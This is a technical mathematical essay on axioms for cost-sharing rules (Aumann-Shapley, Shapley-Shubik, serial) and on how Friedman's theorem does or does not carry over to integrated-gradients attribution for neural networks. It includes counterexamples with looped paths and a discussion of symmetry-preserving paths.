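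$$\int_0^1 2t \cdot t\, dt = \frac23 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \int_0^1 t^2\, dt = \frac13 .$$

Then the length alone grows from 1 to 2, which adds 1 to agent 2's share, so the serial shares are $(\frac23, \frac43)$, the Aumann-Shapley shares in reverse order.

| Cost function | Demands | Aumann-Shapley | Shapley-Shubik | Serial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1^2x_2$ | (1, 2) | 4/3, 2/3 | 1, 1 | 2/3, 4/3 |
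| $x_1^2x_2$ | (1, 10) | 20/3, 10/3 | 5, 5 | 2/3, 28/3 |
| $(x_1+x_2)^3$ | (1, 2) | 9, 18 | 10, 17 | 4, 23 |

When agent 2 asks for a tunnel of 10 metres instead of 2, agent 1's bill rises fivefold under the Aumann-Shapley and Shapley-Shubik rules but stays at $\frac23$ under the serial rule.

### Friedman and Moulin's characterisations

Friedman and Moulin compared the rules by adding four conditions to additivity and dummy. As before, scale invariance means that changing a unit of measurement must not change the shares, and demand monotonicity means that an agent who demands more must not pay less. The other two conditions apply only to homogeneous goods, where $F(x) = c(x_1 + \dots + x_n)$. Proportionality, which they call average cost pricing for homogeneous goods, requires shares to be proportional to demands. The upper bound caps each share. A natural cap for agent $i$ is $c(nx_i)$,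 the cost of serving $n$ agents who each demand as much as agent $i$.

| Condition | Aumann-Shapley | Shapley-Shubik | Serial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale invariance | yes | yes | no |
| Demand monotonicity | no | yes | yes |
| Proportionality | yes | no | no |
| Upper bound | no | no | yes |

They prove that, among additive rules that satisfy dummy, two conditions are enough to characterise each of the three rules except Shapley-Shubik. Its two conditions, scale invariance and demand monotonicity, admit all the random order methods, and adding anonymity leaves only the Shapley-Shubik rule.

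The proof for Aumann-Shapley can follow the earlier example of chairs and tables, where rescaling turned weighted sums into homogeneous goods and additivity extended the result to polynomials. For the serial rule, demand monotonicity leads to fixed production schedules that stop producing each good once its demand is met. Suppose the cost $c$ is zero up to a total output of $nx_i$ and positive afterwards. The cap makes agent $i$'s share zero, so good $i$ must reach $x_i$ before total output exceeds $nx_i$, even if all the other agents demand far more. This holds for every $x_i$, so the output of good $i$ never falls below the average output of the $n$ goods. The same is true of every good, so all outputs must rise together until one agent's demand is met.

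No additive rule that satisfies the dummy axiom meets any other pair of these conditions. The cap and proportionality conflict directly. For the cost function $(x_1+x_2)^3$ with demands $(1,2)$, agent 1's proportional share is 9, which exceeds the cap of $c(2) = 8$.

Demand monotonicity conflicts with proportionality because the schedules are fixed. If everyone wants at least one unit, the split of the cost of the first unit of total output cannot depend on how much more anyone wants, but proportionality requires it to.

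Scale invariance conflicts with the cap. Suppose agent 1 wants 1 unit and agent 2 wants 1,000. Agent 1 must be fully served before total output exceeds 2, when agent 2 has received at most about a thousandth of its demand. The limit is still 2 if agent 2 wants a million or a billion units, so this fraction can be made arbitrarily small. By scale invariance, all these problems use the same path, rescaled to the demands, so agent 1 must be fully served before agent 2 receives anything. Exchanging the two agents' demands requires the opposite order, but scale invariance requires the same path in that case too.

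### Changing a unit

The serial rule depends heavily on units in the tunnel example. Suppose length is measured in 2-metre sections, so agent 2 orders one section instead of 2 metres. The cost function becomes $2x_1^2x_2$ and the demands become $(1,1)$, so the serial path is the straight line. Agent 1 now pays $\int_0^1 4t^2\,dt = \frac43$, twice as much as before for the same tunnel.

| Unit of length | Agent 2's demand | Agent 1 pays | Agent 2 pays |
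|---|---|---|---|
| 2 metres | 1 | 1.333 | 0.667 |
| 1 metre | 2 | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| 1 centimetre | 200 | 0.007 | 1.993 |

Under the serial rule, choosing a suitable unit of length can produce any split in which both agents pay something. The choice of unit does not affect the Aumann-Shapley and Shapley-Shubik shares. The serial rule therefore makes most sense when the goods have a natural common unit, as when households draw water from the same well at different distances. Raising demands at equal speed has no obvious meaning when one demand is for telephone calls and the other is for freight.

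A better choice of path does not solve the problem. Téjédo and Truchon report a theorem by Kolpin that no extension of the serial rule to several goods is both additive and scale invariant. If we also assume dummy, the polynomial identity used earlier for Aumann-Shapley prices gives a short demonstration:

$$6x_1^2x_2 = (2x_1+x_2)^3 - 2(x_1+x_2)^3 - 6x_1^3 + x_2^3 .$$

With demands $(1,2)$, the only change from the earlier calculation is in $(x_1+x_2)^3$, where the one-good serial rule splits the cost of 27 into 4 and 23 instead of 9 and 18. By additivity, the shares for the tunnel would have to be

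$$\frac{32 - 8 - 6}{6} = 3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{32 - 46 + 8}{6} = -1 .$$

Agent 1 would pay 3 for a tunnel that costs 2, and agent 2 would receive 1 for having it dug.

### Paying less by demanding more

The Aumann-Shapley rule violates demand monotonicity. Let $F(x_1,x_2) = \min(x_1,x_2)$, so that each matched pair of units costs 1, and let agent 2 want 3 units. If agent 1 wants 1 unit, good 1 is scarcer all along the straight line from zero to $(1,3)$, so every increase in cost comes from good 1 and agent 1 pays the whole cost of 1. If agent 1 wants 4 units, good 2 is scarcer all along the line to $(4,3)$, so agent 2 pays the whole cost of 3 and agent 1 pays nothing. Agent 1 could therefore avoid paying by demanding extra units that nobody needs.

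The Shapley-Shubik rule splits the cost equally in both cases, because neither agent causes any cost alone. Agent 1's share therefore rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

The same fault occurs without the kink in $\min(x_1,x_2)$. For example, $F = x_1x_2/(x_1+x_2)$ is smooth away from zero, and agent 1's Aumann-Shapley share is $x_1x_2^2/(x_1+x_2)^2$. With $x_2 = 3$, this share rises to 0.75 at $x_1 = 3$ and then falls, reaching 0.48 at $x_1 = 12$.

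In both examples the marginal cost of good 1 falls as its own output rises. The result that Sun and Sundararajan cite for increasing marginal costs is Redekop's, and it shows that the fault disappears for convex cost functions. When $F$ is twice differentiable, we can see this by differentiating agent 1's share with respect to agent 1's demand:

$$\frac{\partial A_1}{\partial x_1} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_1}(tx)\, dt + x_1\int_0^1 t\, \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_1^2}(tx)\, dt .$$

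The first integral is never negative, because costs never fall as demands grow. The second is never negative if the marginal cost of good 1 does not fall as its output rises. This condition holds for every convex cost function and for the tunnel. For a firm whose costs all have this shape, demand monotonicity is no reason to prefer the Shapley-Shubik rule to Aumann-Shapley.

For general costs, a simple case shows why scale invariance and demand monotonicity together leave only random orders. Suppose two agents need a machine costing 1 once the output of good 1 has reached $a$ and the output of good 2 has reached $b$. On any path, the agent whose good reaches its threshold last pays for the machine, so agent 1's share is the total weight on the paths where good 1 is last. If agent 1 demands more, scale invariance stretches every path in the direction of good 1. Good 1 then passes $a$ earlier,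 so agent 1's share cannot rise. Under demand monotonicity it cannot fall either, so it must be the same wherever the thresholds lie. This is possible only if, on every path, one good is finished before the other is started. With more agents, the same argument applies to each pair.

Demand monotonicity concerns only the agent whose demand changes. *On demand responsiveness in additive cost sharing* (Moulin and Sprumont, 2005) also considers the effect on the other agents. Under its solidarity axiom, an increase in one agent's demand cannot raise a second agent's payment while lowering a third's.

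The Shapley-Shubik rule violates this axiom when the cost is $x_1x_2 + \max(x_1,x_3)$. Suppose agent 2 wants 1 unit and agent 3 wants 2. If agent 1 wants nothing, agent 2 pays 0 and agent 3 pays 2. If agent 1 wants 1 unit, agent 2 pays 0.5 and agent 3 pays 1.5. This seems reasonable, since agent 1's demand creates a new cost that involves agent 2, while agent 1 now pays part of a cost that agent 3 used to bear alone. Moulin and Sprumont show that solidarity leads to methods that divide the total in proportion to rescaled demands. These methods make agents share costs they have no part in, which violates the dummy axiom.

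### Changing the whole measuring scale

*Ordinal cost sharing* (Sprumont, 1998) uses an ordinality axiom that is stronger than scale invariance. It requires that the shares stay the same under essentially any increasing transformation of a measuring scale, including those that stretch some parts of the scale more than others.

For instance, agent 1 could specify the tunnel's cross-sectional area $z_1 = x_1^2$ instead of its width. A tunnel 1 metre wide has a cross-section of 1 square metre, so the demands are still $(1,2)$, but the cost function is now $z_1x_2$.

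| Agent 1 specifies | Aumann-Shapley | Shapley-Shubik | Serial |
|---|---|---|---|
| width | 4/3, 2/3 | 1, 1 | 2/3, 4/3 |
| cross-sectional area | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 3/2 |

Only the Shapley-Shubik shares stay the same after the change. They depend on the cost of meeting each demand in full or not at all, and a new scale does not affect those costs. The straight line in width and length is a curve in area and length, so the Aumann-Shapley rule measures marginal costs at different tunnels depending on how agent 1 describes the order.

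Ordinality also reduces the additive rules with dummy to random orders, even without demand monotonicity. In the machine example, a nonlinear change of scale can move the threshold $a$ to any other level below agent 1's demand without changing the demand itself, so agent 1's share must be the same for all these thresholds. Sprumont used ordinality in an axiomatisation of the Shapley-Shubik rule. He also proposed an ordinal alternative to Aumann-Shapley that still charges average cost for homogeneous goods.

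Whether ordinality is reasonable depends on what is being demanded. A tunnel's size can be described equally well by its width or its area, but few people would measure water by the square of its volume. When quantities have a meaningful scale, ordinality makes the rule ignore it, which discards information about how costs build up between zero and the final demand.

### Serial rules without additivity

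Units also affect whom the serial rule protects. Let the cost be $(10x_1+x_2)^2$ with demands $(1,2)$, so that a unit of good 1 has ten times the effect of a unit of good 2. Friedman and Moulin's serial rule charges 110 to agent 1 and 34 to agent 2. If agent 1's demand rises to 2, agent 2's bill rises to 44. The rule doesn't protect agent 2 from this increase, even though agent 2 was paying far less, because it counts agent 2 as the larger demander, with 2 units against agent 1's original 1.

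Koster discusses the serial principle, which compares agents by what they pay instead of by the quantity they demand. It requires that if agent 2 pays no more than agent 1, a further increase in agent 1's demand not affect agent 2's bill. Friedman and Moulin's rule violates the principle, as this example shows.

The Moulin-Shenker rule satisfies it by equalising spending instead of production speed. Good $i$ grows at a rate of one divided by its marginal cost, so every agent still being served spends at the same rate. Here good 2 grows ten times as fast as good 1. Agent 2's 2 units are complete when good 1 has reached 0.2, at a cost of 16, of which each agent pays 8. Agent 1 then pays for the rest, which brings the bills to 136 and 8, and agent 2 would still pay 8 if agent 1 demanded more.

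Sprumont axiomatised two ordinal extensions of the serial rule. One of them, the axial serial rule, uses stand-alone costs, meaning what each demand would cost by itself. As Téjédo and Truchon describe it, the rule reduces every larger demand until its stand-alone cost equals the smallest one, splits the resulting cost equally, and then repeats the step for the remaining agents. In this example the stand-alone costs are 100 and 4, so the rule cuts agent 1's demand to 0.2 and gives the same bills of 136 and 8.

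Téjédo and Truchon object that Sprumont's characterisation of the axial rule tacitly assumes that demands for different goods should be compared by their stand-alone costs. They show that other bases of comparison lead to other rules that satisfy all the same axioms.

As Koster notes, the Moulin-Shenker rule is also scale invariant and demand monotonic. But it is not additive, so the bills depend on whether the agents keep separate accounts for each facility or a single account for all of them. Suppose the agents also share a second facility, which costs $(x_1+10x_2)^2$. With separate accounts, agent 1 pays 136 for one facility and 2 for the other, 138 in all. With a single account, the combined cost is symmetric in the two goods, so both grow at the same speed and agent 1 pays 121. (Koster assumes that marginal costs are never zero, which a tiny extra charge per unit would ensure.) Merging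 the accounts would therefore save agent 1 17 and cost agent 2 17 more.

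## Carrying the theorem from cost functions to neural networks

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a faulty attribution method from a faulty model. They argued for integrated gradients by claiming that only path methods satisfy certain axioms and that the straight line is the natural path to choose. The first claim relies on Friedman's theorem, which is about cost functions. Networks differ from cost functions in several ways, one of which makes the first claim false.

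### Proposition 2

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* states in Proposition 2 that path methods are "the only attribution methods that always satisfy" four axioms: implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. It gives no proof and refers to Friedman's 2004 article. Remark 4 justifies relying on that article on the grounds that cost sharing is mathematically the same problem as attribution with the baseline fixed at zero.

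Sundararajan had been more cautious in a 2011 paper with Sun. They pointed out that an attribution problem can start from any values and that its function can decrease, and wrote only that they suspected an analogue of Friedman's theorem would hold.

Lundstrom and colleagues compared the two settings in detail:

| | Friedman's theorem | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Function | never falls when an input rises | can rise and fall |
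| Smoothness | continuously differentiable | ReLU and max create kinks |
| Baseline | zero, with all demands above it | any input, with final values above or below it |
| Value at the baseline | zero | any number |
| Attributions | never negative | can be negative |

To test Proposition 2, we also have to interpret the term "path methods". It must include averages of single-path methods, because these averages satisfy the same four axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues mention one such average, the Shapley-Shubik rule. They describe the paths as monotone in their text but not in their formal definition. Friedman's theorem covers only monotone paths, so Lundstrom and colleagues interpret the proposition as the claim that every method that satisfies the four axioms is a mixture of monotone path methods.

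### Paths that double back

Take $F(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The path goes once counterclockwise around the unit square, then right and up to the input.

| Movement | Change in $F$ | Attributed to |
|---|---|---|
| right to (1,0) | 0 | |
| up to (1,1) | +1 | $x_2$ |
| left to (0,1) | −1 | $x_1$ |
| down to (0,0) | 0 | |
| right to (1,0) | 0 | |
| up to (1,1) | +1 | $x_2$ |

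The attributions are $-1$ for $x_1$ and $2$ for $x_2$. $F$ is non-decreasing in each input on this square, so no monotone path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, or mixture of such paths, can give either input a negative attribution. But the looped path satisfies all four axioms, because the proofs that path methods satisfy them do not assume a monotone path, so Proposition 2 is false on this reading.

Friedman's theorem excludes paths with loops only by requiring non-negative cost shares. We can't simply impose the same requirement on neural networks, because a network's output can be lower at the input than at the baseline, and by completeness some attribution must then be negative. But dropping the requirement altogether allows paths with loops. Each further counterclockwise loop moves another 1 of attribution from $x_1$ to $x_2$, and each clockwise loop moves 1 back. We can average such paths to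 get any two attributions that add up to 1, so for this function the four axioms require nothing beyond completeness.

Lundstrom and colleagues published a shorter counterexample. It uses the same function but the input $(1,0)$, and the path goes up to $(0,1)$, right to $(1,1)$ and down to $(1,0)$. The attributions are $1$ and $-1$, even though $F$ is zero at both ends and $x_2$ finishes where it started.

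This path also shows that completeness does not always imply Sensitivity(a), contrary to what Sundararajan and colleagues state. Sensitivity(a) requires that if the baseline and the input differ in only one feature and the output changes, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. Completeness does imply this for monotone paths, because the other features never move. But suppose that $F = x_1(1-x_2)$ and the path goes from $(0,0)$ through $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ to $(1,0)$. The output rises from 0 to 1, and only $x_1$ differs between the baseline and the input. Yet $x_1$ gets zero attribution, because it moves while $x_2 = 1$, where $F$ is zero. The whole change is attributed to $x_2$ when it returns from 1 to 0.

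It would be convenient to dismiss paths that double back as a mathematical nuisance, but some useful methods have them. One is conductance, which attributes a prediction to neurons inside the network. It moves the input along the straight line and tracks the neurons in a hidden layer as it goes. As Lundstrom and colleagues explain, this is a path method for the part of the network after that layer, and its path may not be monotone. Suppose a single input $z$ rises from 0 to 1, two neurons have the values $h_1 = 4z(1-z)$ and $h_2 = z$, and the output is $h_1h_2$. The first neuron rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Its attribution is

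$$\int_0^1 z\,(4-8z)\,dz = -\frac23,$$

and the second neuron gets $\frac23$. A monotone path would have to keep $h_1$ at zero throughout and would give both neurons nothing, which hides what happened in between.

### Conjecture 1

Lundstrom and colleagues asked whether the claim would hold if all paths were allowed. They conjectured (Conjecture 1) that a method for deep learning models satisfies the four axioms if and only if, for a fixed baseline, it is a mixture of path methods whose paths have bounded length.

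The bound is needed because an average over longer and longer paths can be infinite. With $F = x_1x_2$, a path that makes $m$ clockwise loops and then follows the straight line gives attributions of $\frac12 + m$ to $x_1$ and $\frac12 - m$ to $x_2$. If we put weight $\frac12$ on the path with 2 loops, $\frac14$ on the one with 4, $\frac18$ on the one with 8 and so on, each path adds 1 to the average number of loops, so the attribution to $x_1$ is infinite.

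Mixtures of bounded length satisfy the axioms, but whether any other method does is an open question. The step of Friedman's proof that uses linearity and dummy still holds, so the attribution to $x_i$ depends on the model only through $\partial F/\partial x_i$. The next step represents this dependence as an integral, which requires non-negative shares. Without them, the attribution could depend on $\partial F/\partial x_i$ in some other way, for example through its rate of change at a single point.

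This suggests a rule for twice-differentiable models of two inputs. None of the papers discussed here contains it, but it is easy to check:

$$A_1 = \mathrm{IG}_1 + \frac{\partial^2F}{\partial x_1\partial x_2}(x), \qquad A_2 = \mathrm{IG}_2 - \frac{\partial^2F}{\partial x_1\partial x_2}(x).$$

The rule is complete because the second derivatives cancel in the sum. Differentiation is linear, and the rule depends only on the function, not its implementation. If $F$ does not depend on one of the inputs, the mixed derivative is zero and that input gets its IG attribution, which is zero. All four axioms therefore hold. For $x_1x_2$, the attributions at $(1,1)$ are $\frac32$ and $-\frac12$, the same as for a path that makes one clockwise loop and then follows the straight line.

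For other functions the rule corresponds to many tiny loops. Going clockwise around a square of side $h$ next to $x$ moves about $h^2\,\partial^2F/\partial x_1\partial x_2$ from $x_2$ to $x_1$. Moving the whole second derivative takes $1/h^2$ loops with a total length of $4/h$, which grows without limit as the square shrinks.

To see that no mixture of bounded length gives the same rule, take the functions

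$$F_k(x_1,x_2) = \frac{x_1\sin(k(x_2-1))}{k}, \qquad k = 1, 2, 3, \dots,$$

with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The derivative of $F_k$ in $x_1$ is never larger than $1/k$ in absolute value. A path of length at most $L$ can therefore attribute at most $L/k$ to $x_1$, and the same goes for any mixture of such paths. But the mixed derivative at the input is $\cos 0 = 1$ for every $k$, so the rule attributes at least $1 - 1/k$ to $x_1$. This is more than $L/k$ as soon as $k$ exceeds $L+1$. Whatever bound we choose, some $F_k$ violates it.

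Multiplying the second derivative by $\Delta_1\Delta_2$ ensures that an input that doesn't change gets zero attribution, and that changing an input's unit or zero point doesn't affect the attributions. The argument with $F_k$ still works because $\Delta_1\Delta_2 = 1$ there.

The formula refutes the conjecture only for twice-differentiable models, but the conjecture covers all deep learning models, including ReLU networks, which may have no second derivative at $x$. An abstract argument extends the refutation to all models. For baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the mixed derivative at the input is a linear function of $F$, and it is zero for every smooth sum $g(x_1) + h(x_2)$. The axiom of choice lets us extend it to a linear function $D$ that is defined for every real-valued function on the square and is zero for every such sum, smooth or not. The new method gives $x_1$ its Shapley-Shubik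 attribution plus $D(F)$, and $x_2$ its Shapley-Shubik attribution minus $D(F)$. For other baselines and inputs, it uses the Shapley-Shubik rule alone. The method is defined for every model, because the rule depends only on the values of $F$ at the corners of the box, and it satisfies all four axioms. The functions $F_k$ again show that it is not a mixture of bounded length.

So Conjecture 1 is false as stated if its class of models includes the functions $F_k$. It should include them, since they are products and sines that a network with smooth layers can compute. For ReLU networks the extended rule is useless in practice, because the argument proves that $D$ exists without showing how to calculate it. There appears to be no published proof or refutation of the conjecture.

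Both versions of the rule are discontinuous, because $\partial F_k/\partial x_1$ shrinks to zero but the attribution to $x_1$ does not. For continuously differentiable models, the only missing assumption seems to be a continuity condition. Suppose the attribution to each $x_i$ must stay within a fixed multiple of the largest value of $|\partial F/\partial x_i|$. We can then represent the rule as a flow, as in Friedman's theorem, except that the flow can also run backwards. On a finite grid, such a flow splits into routes from $x'$ to $x$ and closed loops. A path from $x'$ can go out to a loop, around it, back the same way and on to $x$, and the contributions from the outward and return segments cancel. With suitable weights, such paths reproduce the whole flow. Fanale (2026) also derives an integral representation for attribution methods in the preprint *GRALIS*, but assumes continuity from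 the start and so doesn't address the conjecture.

### Non-decreasing positivity

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired Proposition 2 by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity (NDP), which requires that if $F$ never falls along any monotone path from $x'$ to $x$, no attribution is negative. The direction is from baseline to input, so if $x_1$ starts at 5 and ends at 2, $F$ must not fall as $x_1$ decreases. The idea is that if moving an input towards its final value never lowers the output, the attribution should not treat that input as having lowered it.

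NDP replaces the economists' ban on negative shares with one that applies only when the model behaves like a cost function. It excludes the path around the unit square and the rule with the second derivative, because both give a negative attribution for $x_1x_2$. The theorem is then that, for a fixed baseline and continuously differentiable models, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and NDP if and only if it is a mixture of monotone path methods.

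The proof turns the model into a cost function, applies Friedman's theorem and then undoes the changes. It first shows that the model's values outside the box between $x'$ and $x$ don't affect the attributions. If $G$ and $H$ agree inside the box, then $G-H$ and $H-G$ are both zero there, so both are non-decreasing from $x'$ to $x$. By NDP, all attributions for both differences are non-negative. By linearity, the attributions for $G-H$ are the negatives of those for $H-G$, so they are all zero, and $G$ and $H$ have the same attributions.

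Next, we measure each input coordinate by its distance from the baseline in the direction of its final value. The baseline becomes zero and the input becomes $(|\Delta_1|, \dots, |\Delta_n|)$. This only rewrites one attribution problem in new coordinates. It doesn't compare the method's answers to different problems, so it doesn't assume affine scale invariance. Monotone paths remain monotone, so NDP still holds. Subtracting the constant $F(x')$, which has zero attributions by the dummy axiom, makes the function zero at the baseline.

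The function may still fall in places. But its partial derivatives are continuous on a closed box, so they are bounded, and we can choose numbers $c_i \geq 0$ large enough that

$$F(y) + c_1y_1 + \dots + c_ny_n$$

never falls when an input rises. This is a cost function, and NDP guarantees non-negative attributions for all cost functions, so Friedman's theorem applies. It gives one mixture of monotone paths that works for all of them.

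The last step is to remove the linear function. Any method that satisfies dummy, linearity and completeness attributes $c_i|\Delta_i|$ of this function to input $i$, as does every path method. Subtracting this amount from both sides shows that the attributions for $F$ equal the mixture of path attributions for $F$.

For example, $F = x_1x_2 - x_1^2$ decreases in $x_1$ on part of the unit square. Its derivative in $x_1$ is $x_2 - 2x_1$, which is at least $-2$ on the square, so $F + 2x_1$ is a cost function there. At $(1,1)$ this cost function equals 2, and IG attributes $\frac32$ to $x_1$ and $\frac12$ to $x_2$. The added term $2x_1$ contributes 2 to the attribution for $x_1$, so subtracting it leaves $-\frac12$ and $\frac12$ for $F$. The negative attribution does not violate NDP because $F$ is not a cost function.

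In 2011, Sun and Sundararajan had already used an axiom much like the missing one, NDP, but only for multilinear functions. Their axiom constrains the sign of each attribution, and it seems to demand more than NDP because it applies to an input $x_i$ even if $F$ decreases in the other inputs. However, Lundstrom and colleagues prove that, given the other axioms, the two conditions are equivalent for models with bounded derivatives. We can add a linear function of the other inputs to make the whole function non-decreasing, and by dummy and linearity this does not affect the attribution to $x_i$.

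Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) state the repaired theorem for real-analytic models, which equal a convergent power series near every point. An axiom may exclude fewer methods when it applies to a smaller class of models, so this version does not follow automatically from a theorem for a larger class. It holds because NDP also makes attributions continuous, by the squeezing argument that Samet and Tauman used for positive prices. Polynomials are real-analytic, and they approximate every continuously differentiable function together with its derivatives, so the attributions for polynomials determine all the others. Networks with kinks need a separate argument, in which smooth functions approximate the network's derivatives.

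*Local Additive Feature Attribution* objects that each characterisation of IG fixes the class of attribution methods and the path in advance. The theorem with NDP does restrict the class to methods that compare an input with a single baseline, but within that class it derives the paths rather than assuming them.

### Two claims from 2020

*Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020), by Shawn Xu, Subhashini Venugopalan and Mukund Sundararajan, introduces a path for images that starts from a blurred picture and gradually removes the blur. To justify using a path at all, the paper cites Friedman's theorem for the claim that only path methods satisfy dummy, linearity, completeness and affine scale invariance.

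Paths can contain loops even under affine scale invariance. The axiom requires the paths in different boxes to be stretched copies of one path, but that path can have any shape. Lundstrom and colleagues use a path that goes once counterclockwise around the unit square, then straight from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, and stretch it to fit each pair of baseline and input. The resulting method satisfies all four axioms. For $F = x_1x_2^2$, its attributions are $-\frac23$ and $\frac53$, which no mixture of monotone paths can produce. The claim holds if NDP is added, but it then follows from the repaired theorem without affine scale invariance.

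Restricting the claim to monotone paths would also exclude the blur path. For example, under heavy blur, a dark pixel surrounded by a bright ring in an otherwise dark picture has roughly the picture's low average brightness. The pixel brightens as the blur shrinks to about the size of the ring, then turns dark again when the blur disappears.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, a paper revised and published in 2020, took more care over the transfer. They wanted uniqueness theorems for two methods, IG and Baseline Shapley, which is the Shapley-Shubik rule applied to a model with any baseline. Instead of citing a cost-sharing theorem directly, they tried to prove that every attribution problem reduces to two cost-sharing problems. Their reduction applies to any method that satisfies linearity and affine scale invariance. They use affine scale invariance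 to move the baseline to zero and make the input non-negative. Then they write $F$ as a difference of two non-decreasing functions,

$$F = \Big(F + c\sum_i x_i\Big) - c\sum_i x_i,$$

where $c$ is large enough to make the first part non-decreasing. By linearity, the attributions for $F$ are the differences between the attributions for the two parts.

This is nearly the same construction as in the proof with NDP, but the result is not a pair of cost-sharing solutions, because the method may give a negative share for one of the parts. For example, let $F = -x_1x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, and use the first looped path, which ends by going right and up. With $c = 1$, the two parts are $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$. Both are proper cost functions on the unit square. The method divides the second part into 1 and 1, but the first into 2 and $-1$. Agent 2 would be paid 1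 for placing an order that never lowers the cost, which no cost-sharing theorem in this tradition allows.

Lundstrom and colleagues refute the reduction with an even simpler method for one input, which attributes $F(x') - F(x)$ to that input. The method is linear and affine scale invariant, but it reverses the sign of every change, so the share is negative whenever the cost rises. Once NDP is added, both parts have non-negative shares and the reduction is correct.

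The two uniqueness claims may still be true even though the reduction fails, because they assume further axioms. For Baseline Shapley, Sundararajan and Najmi also require demand monotonicity and symmetry. When $F = x_1x_2$ and the baseline is zero, a stretched loop attributes $-x_1x_2$ to $x_1$. This attribution falls as $x_1$ rises, so the method violates demand monotonicity.

For IG, they require dummy, linearity, affine scale invariance, symmetry and proportionality. They leave completeness off the list because they regard it as part of the attribution problem, but it has to be included, since a method that doubled every IG attribution would satisfy all the listed axioms. Proportionality excludes the stretched loops. For $(x_1+x_2)^2$ at $(1,1)$, proportionality requires equal attributions, but going once around the square and then right and up gives $-1$ and $5$.

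For polynomial models, the claim about IG holds without NDP. The earlier example of chairs and tables showed how to derive the Aumann-Shapley prices of every polynomial from average costs, changes of unit and addition. The same steps work here, using affine scale invariance to move the baseline to zero. Positivity was needed only to extend the result from polynomials to other smooth functions.

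## Is the straight line the only symmetry-preserving path?

The repaired version of Proposition 2 still allows infinitely many path methods, so the case for integrated gradients (IG) also requires a reason to prefer the straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the simplest path one can define and that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry (their Theorem 1). The theorem is correct for monotone paths when all inputs share one baseline value and one final value. In other cases, many monotone paths preserve symmetry, including the path behind serial cost sharing.

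### Theorem 1 and its proof

Two inputs are symmetric in $F$ if exchanging their values never changes $F$, as with $x_1$ and $x_2$ in $x_1x_2$ or in the logistic function of $x_1 + x_2$. A method is symmetry-preserving if, for every $F$ that is symmetric in $x_i$ and $x_j$,

$$x_i = x_j \ \text{ and } \ x_i' = x_j' \quad \Longrightarrow \quad A_i(x, x', F) = A_j(x, x', F).$$

The condition must hold for every such function, and a path method uses the same path for all of them, so one function with unequal attributions is enough to exclude a path. The proof constructs such a function.

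The proof takes a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones. If the path is not the straight line, two of its coordinates differ at some time, say with $x_i > x_j$. They are equal at the start and end of the path, so there is a longest interval from $t_1$ to $t_2$ around that time during which $x_i > x_j$. Let $a$ and $b$ be their common values at $t_1$ and $t_2$. The test function equals $(x_i - a)(x_j - a)$ during this interval and is constant before and after it. It is symmetric in the two inputs, but during the interval its derivative with respect to each input is the other input minus $a$, so $x_j$ has the larger derivative and should get the larger attribution.

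On the path $(t, t^2)$, for example, $x_1$ is ahead the whole way, so $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and the test function is $x_1x_2$. The attributions are

$$A_1 = \int_0^1 t^2 \cdot 1\, dt = \frac13, \qquad A_2 = \int_0^1 t \cdot 2t\, dt = \frac23 .$$

The published proof leaves out the speeds, which are 1 and $2t$ here, so it would compare the integrals of $t^2$ and $t$. These are $\frac13$ and $\frac12$, which do not add up to 1. The omission matters because an input receives no attribution while it is not changing, however large its derivative, so a larger derivative at every moment does not guarantee a larger attribution.

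*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) gives an illustration for $x_1x_2$ that also repairs this step. On the unit square, the attribution to $x_1$ is $\int x_2\, dx_1$, the area under the path, and the attribution to $x_2$ is the area above it. A monotone path that stays below the diagonal has less than half the square under it, so $x_1$ gets less than $x_2$. The same holds for the smaller square between $(a,a)$ and $(b,b)$.

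The test function needs repair too. The 2017 paper sets it to 0 wherever the smaller of the two inputs is at most $a$, and to $(b-a)^2$ wherever the larger is at least $b$. As Lerma and Lucas point out, the two definitions clash when one input is below $a$ and the other above $b$. They use a product $g(x_i)\,g(x_j)$ instead, where $g$ is a ramp:

$$g(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } z < a \\ z - a & \text{if } a \le z \le b \\ b - a & \text{if } z > b. \end{cases}$$

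This version corrects the paper's formula, which confuses the values $a$ and $b$ with the times at which the path reaches them. On a path that rises monotonically, neither input exceeds $a$ before $t_1$ and neither is below $b$ after $t_2$. The product is constant before $t_1$ and after $t_2$, so only the interval between them affects the attributions.

### Equal endpoints and unequal ones

The proof assumes that a bent path must, at some point, make two coordinates unequal when they should stay equal. This is true for paths from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. But from $(0,0)$ to $(1,2)$, even the straight line $(t, 2t)$ has unequal coordinates for every $t > 0$. Because the two inputs have different final values, the symmetry axiom places no condition on their attributions, so a bent path between these points doesn't violate it.

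Lerma and Lucas therefore proved a narrower theorem. Take a smooth, strictly monotone path on which $x_i$ and $x_j$ start at the same value and end at the same value. Then two statements are equivalent:

- $x_i$ and $x_j$ are equal at every moment along the path.
- $x_i$ and $x_j$ get equal attributions for every function that is symmetric in them, provided that the function is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its steepness is bounded, and differentiable at almost every moment along the path.

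The first statement implies the second because a symmetric function has equal derivatives in $x_i$ and $x_j$ wherever the two are equal, and inputs that stay equal also change at the same rate. The ramp argument proves the converse. "Strictly monotone" means that no input pauses along the path, which excludes even a black pixel compared with a black baseline. The area argument also works for monotone paths that pause, if we round off the corners of the ramp.

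For a greyscale photograph with a black baseline, the theorem requires all pixels with the same final brightness to brighten together. It does not restrict how pixels with different final brightnesses change relative to one another, so it forces the straight line only if the whole photograph is a single shade of grey.

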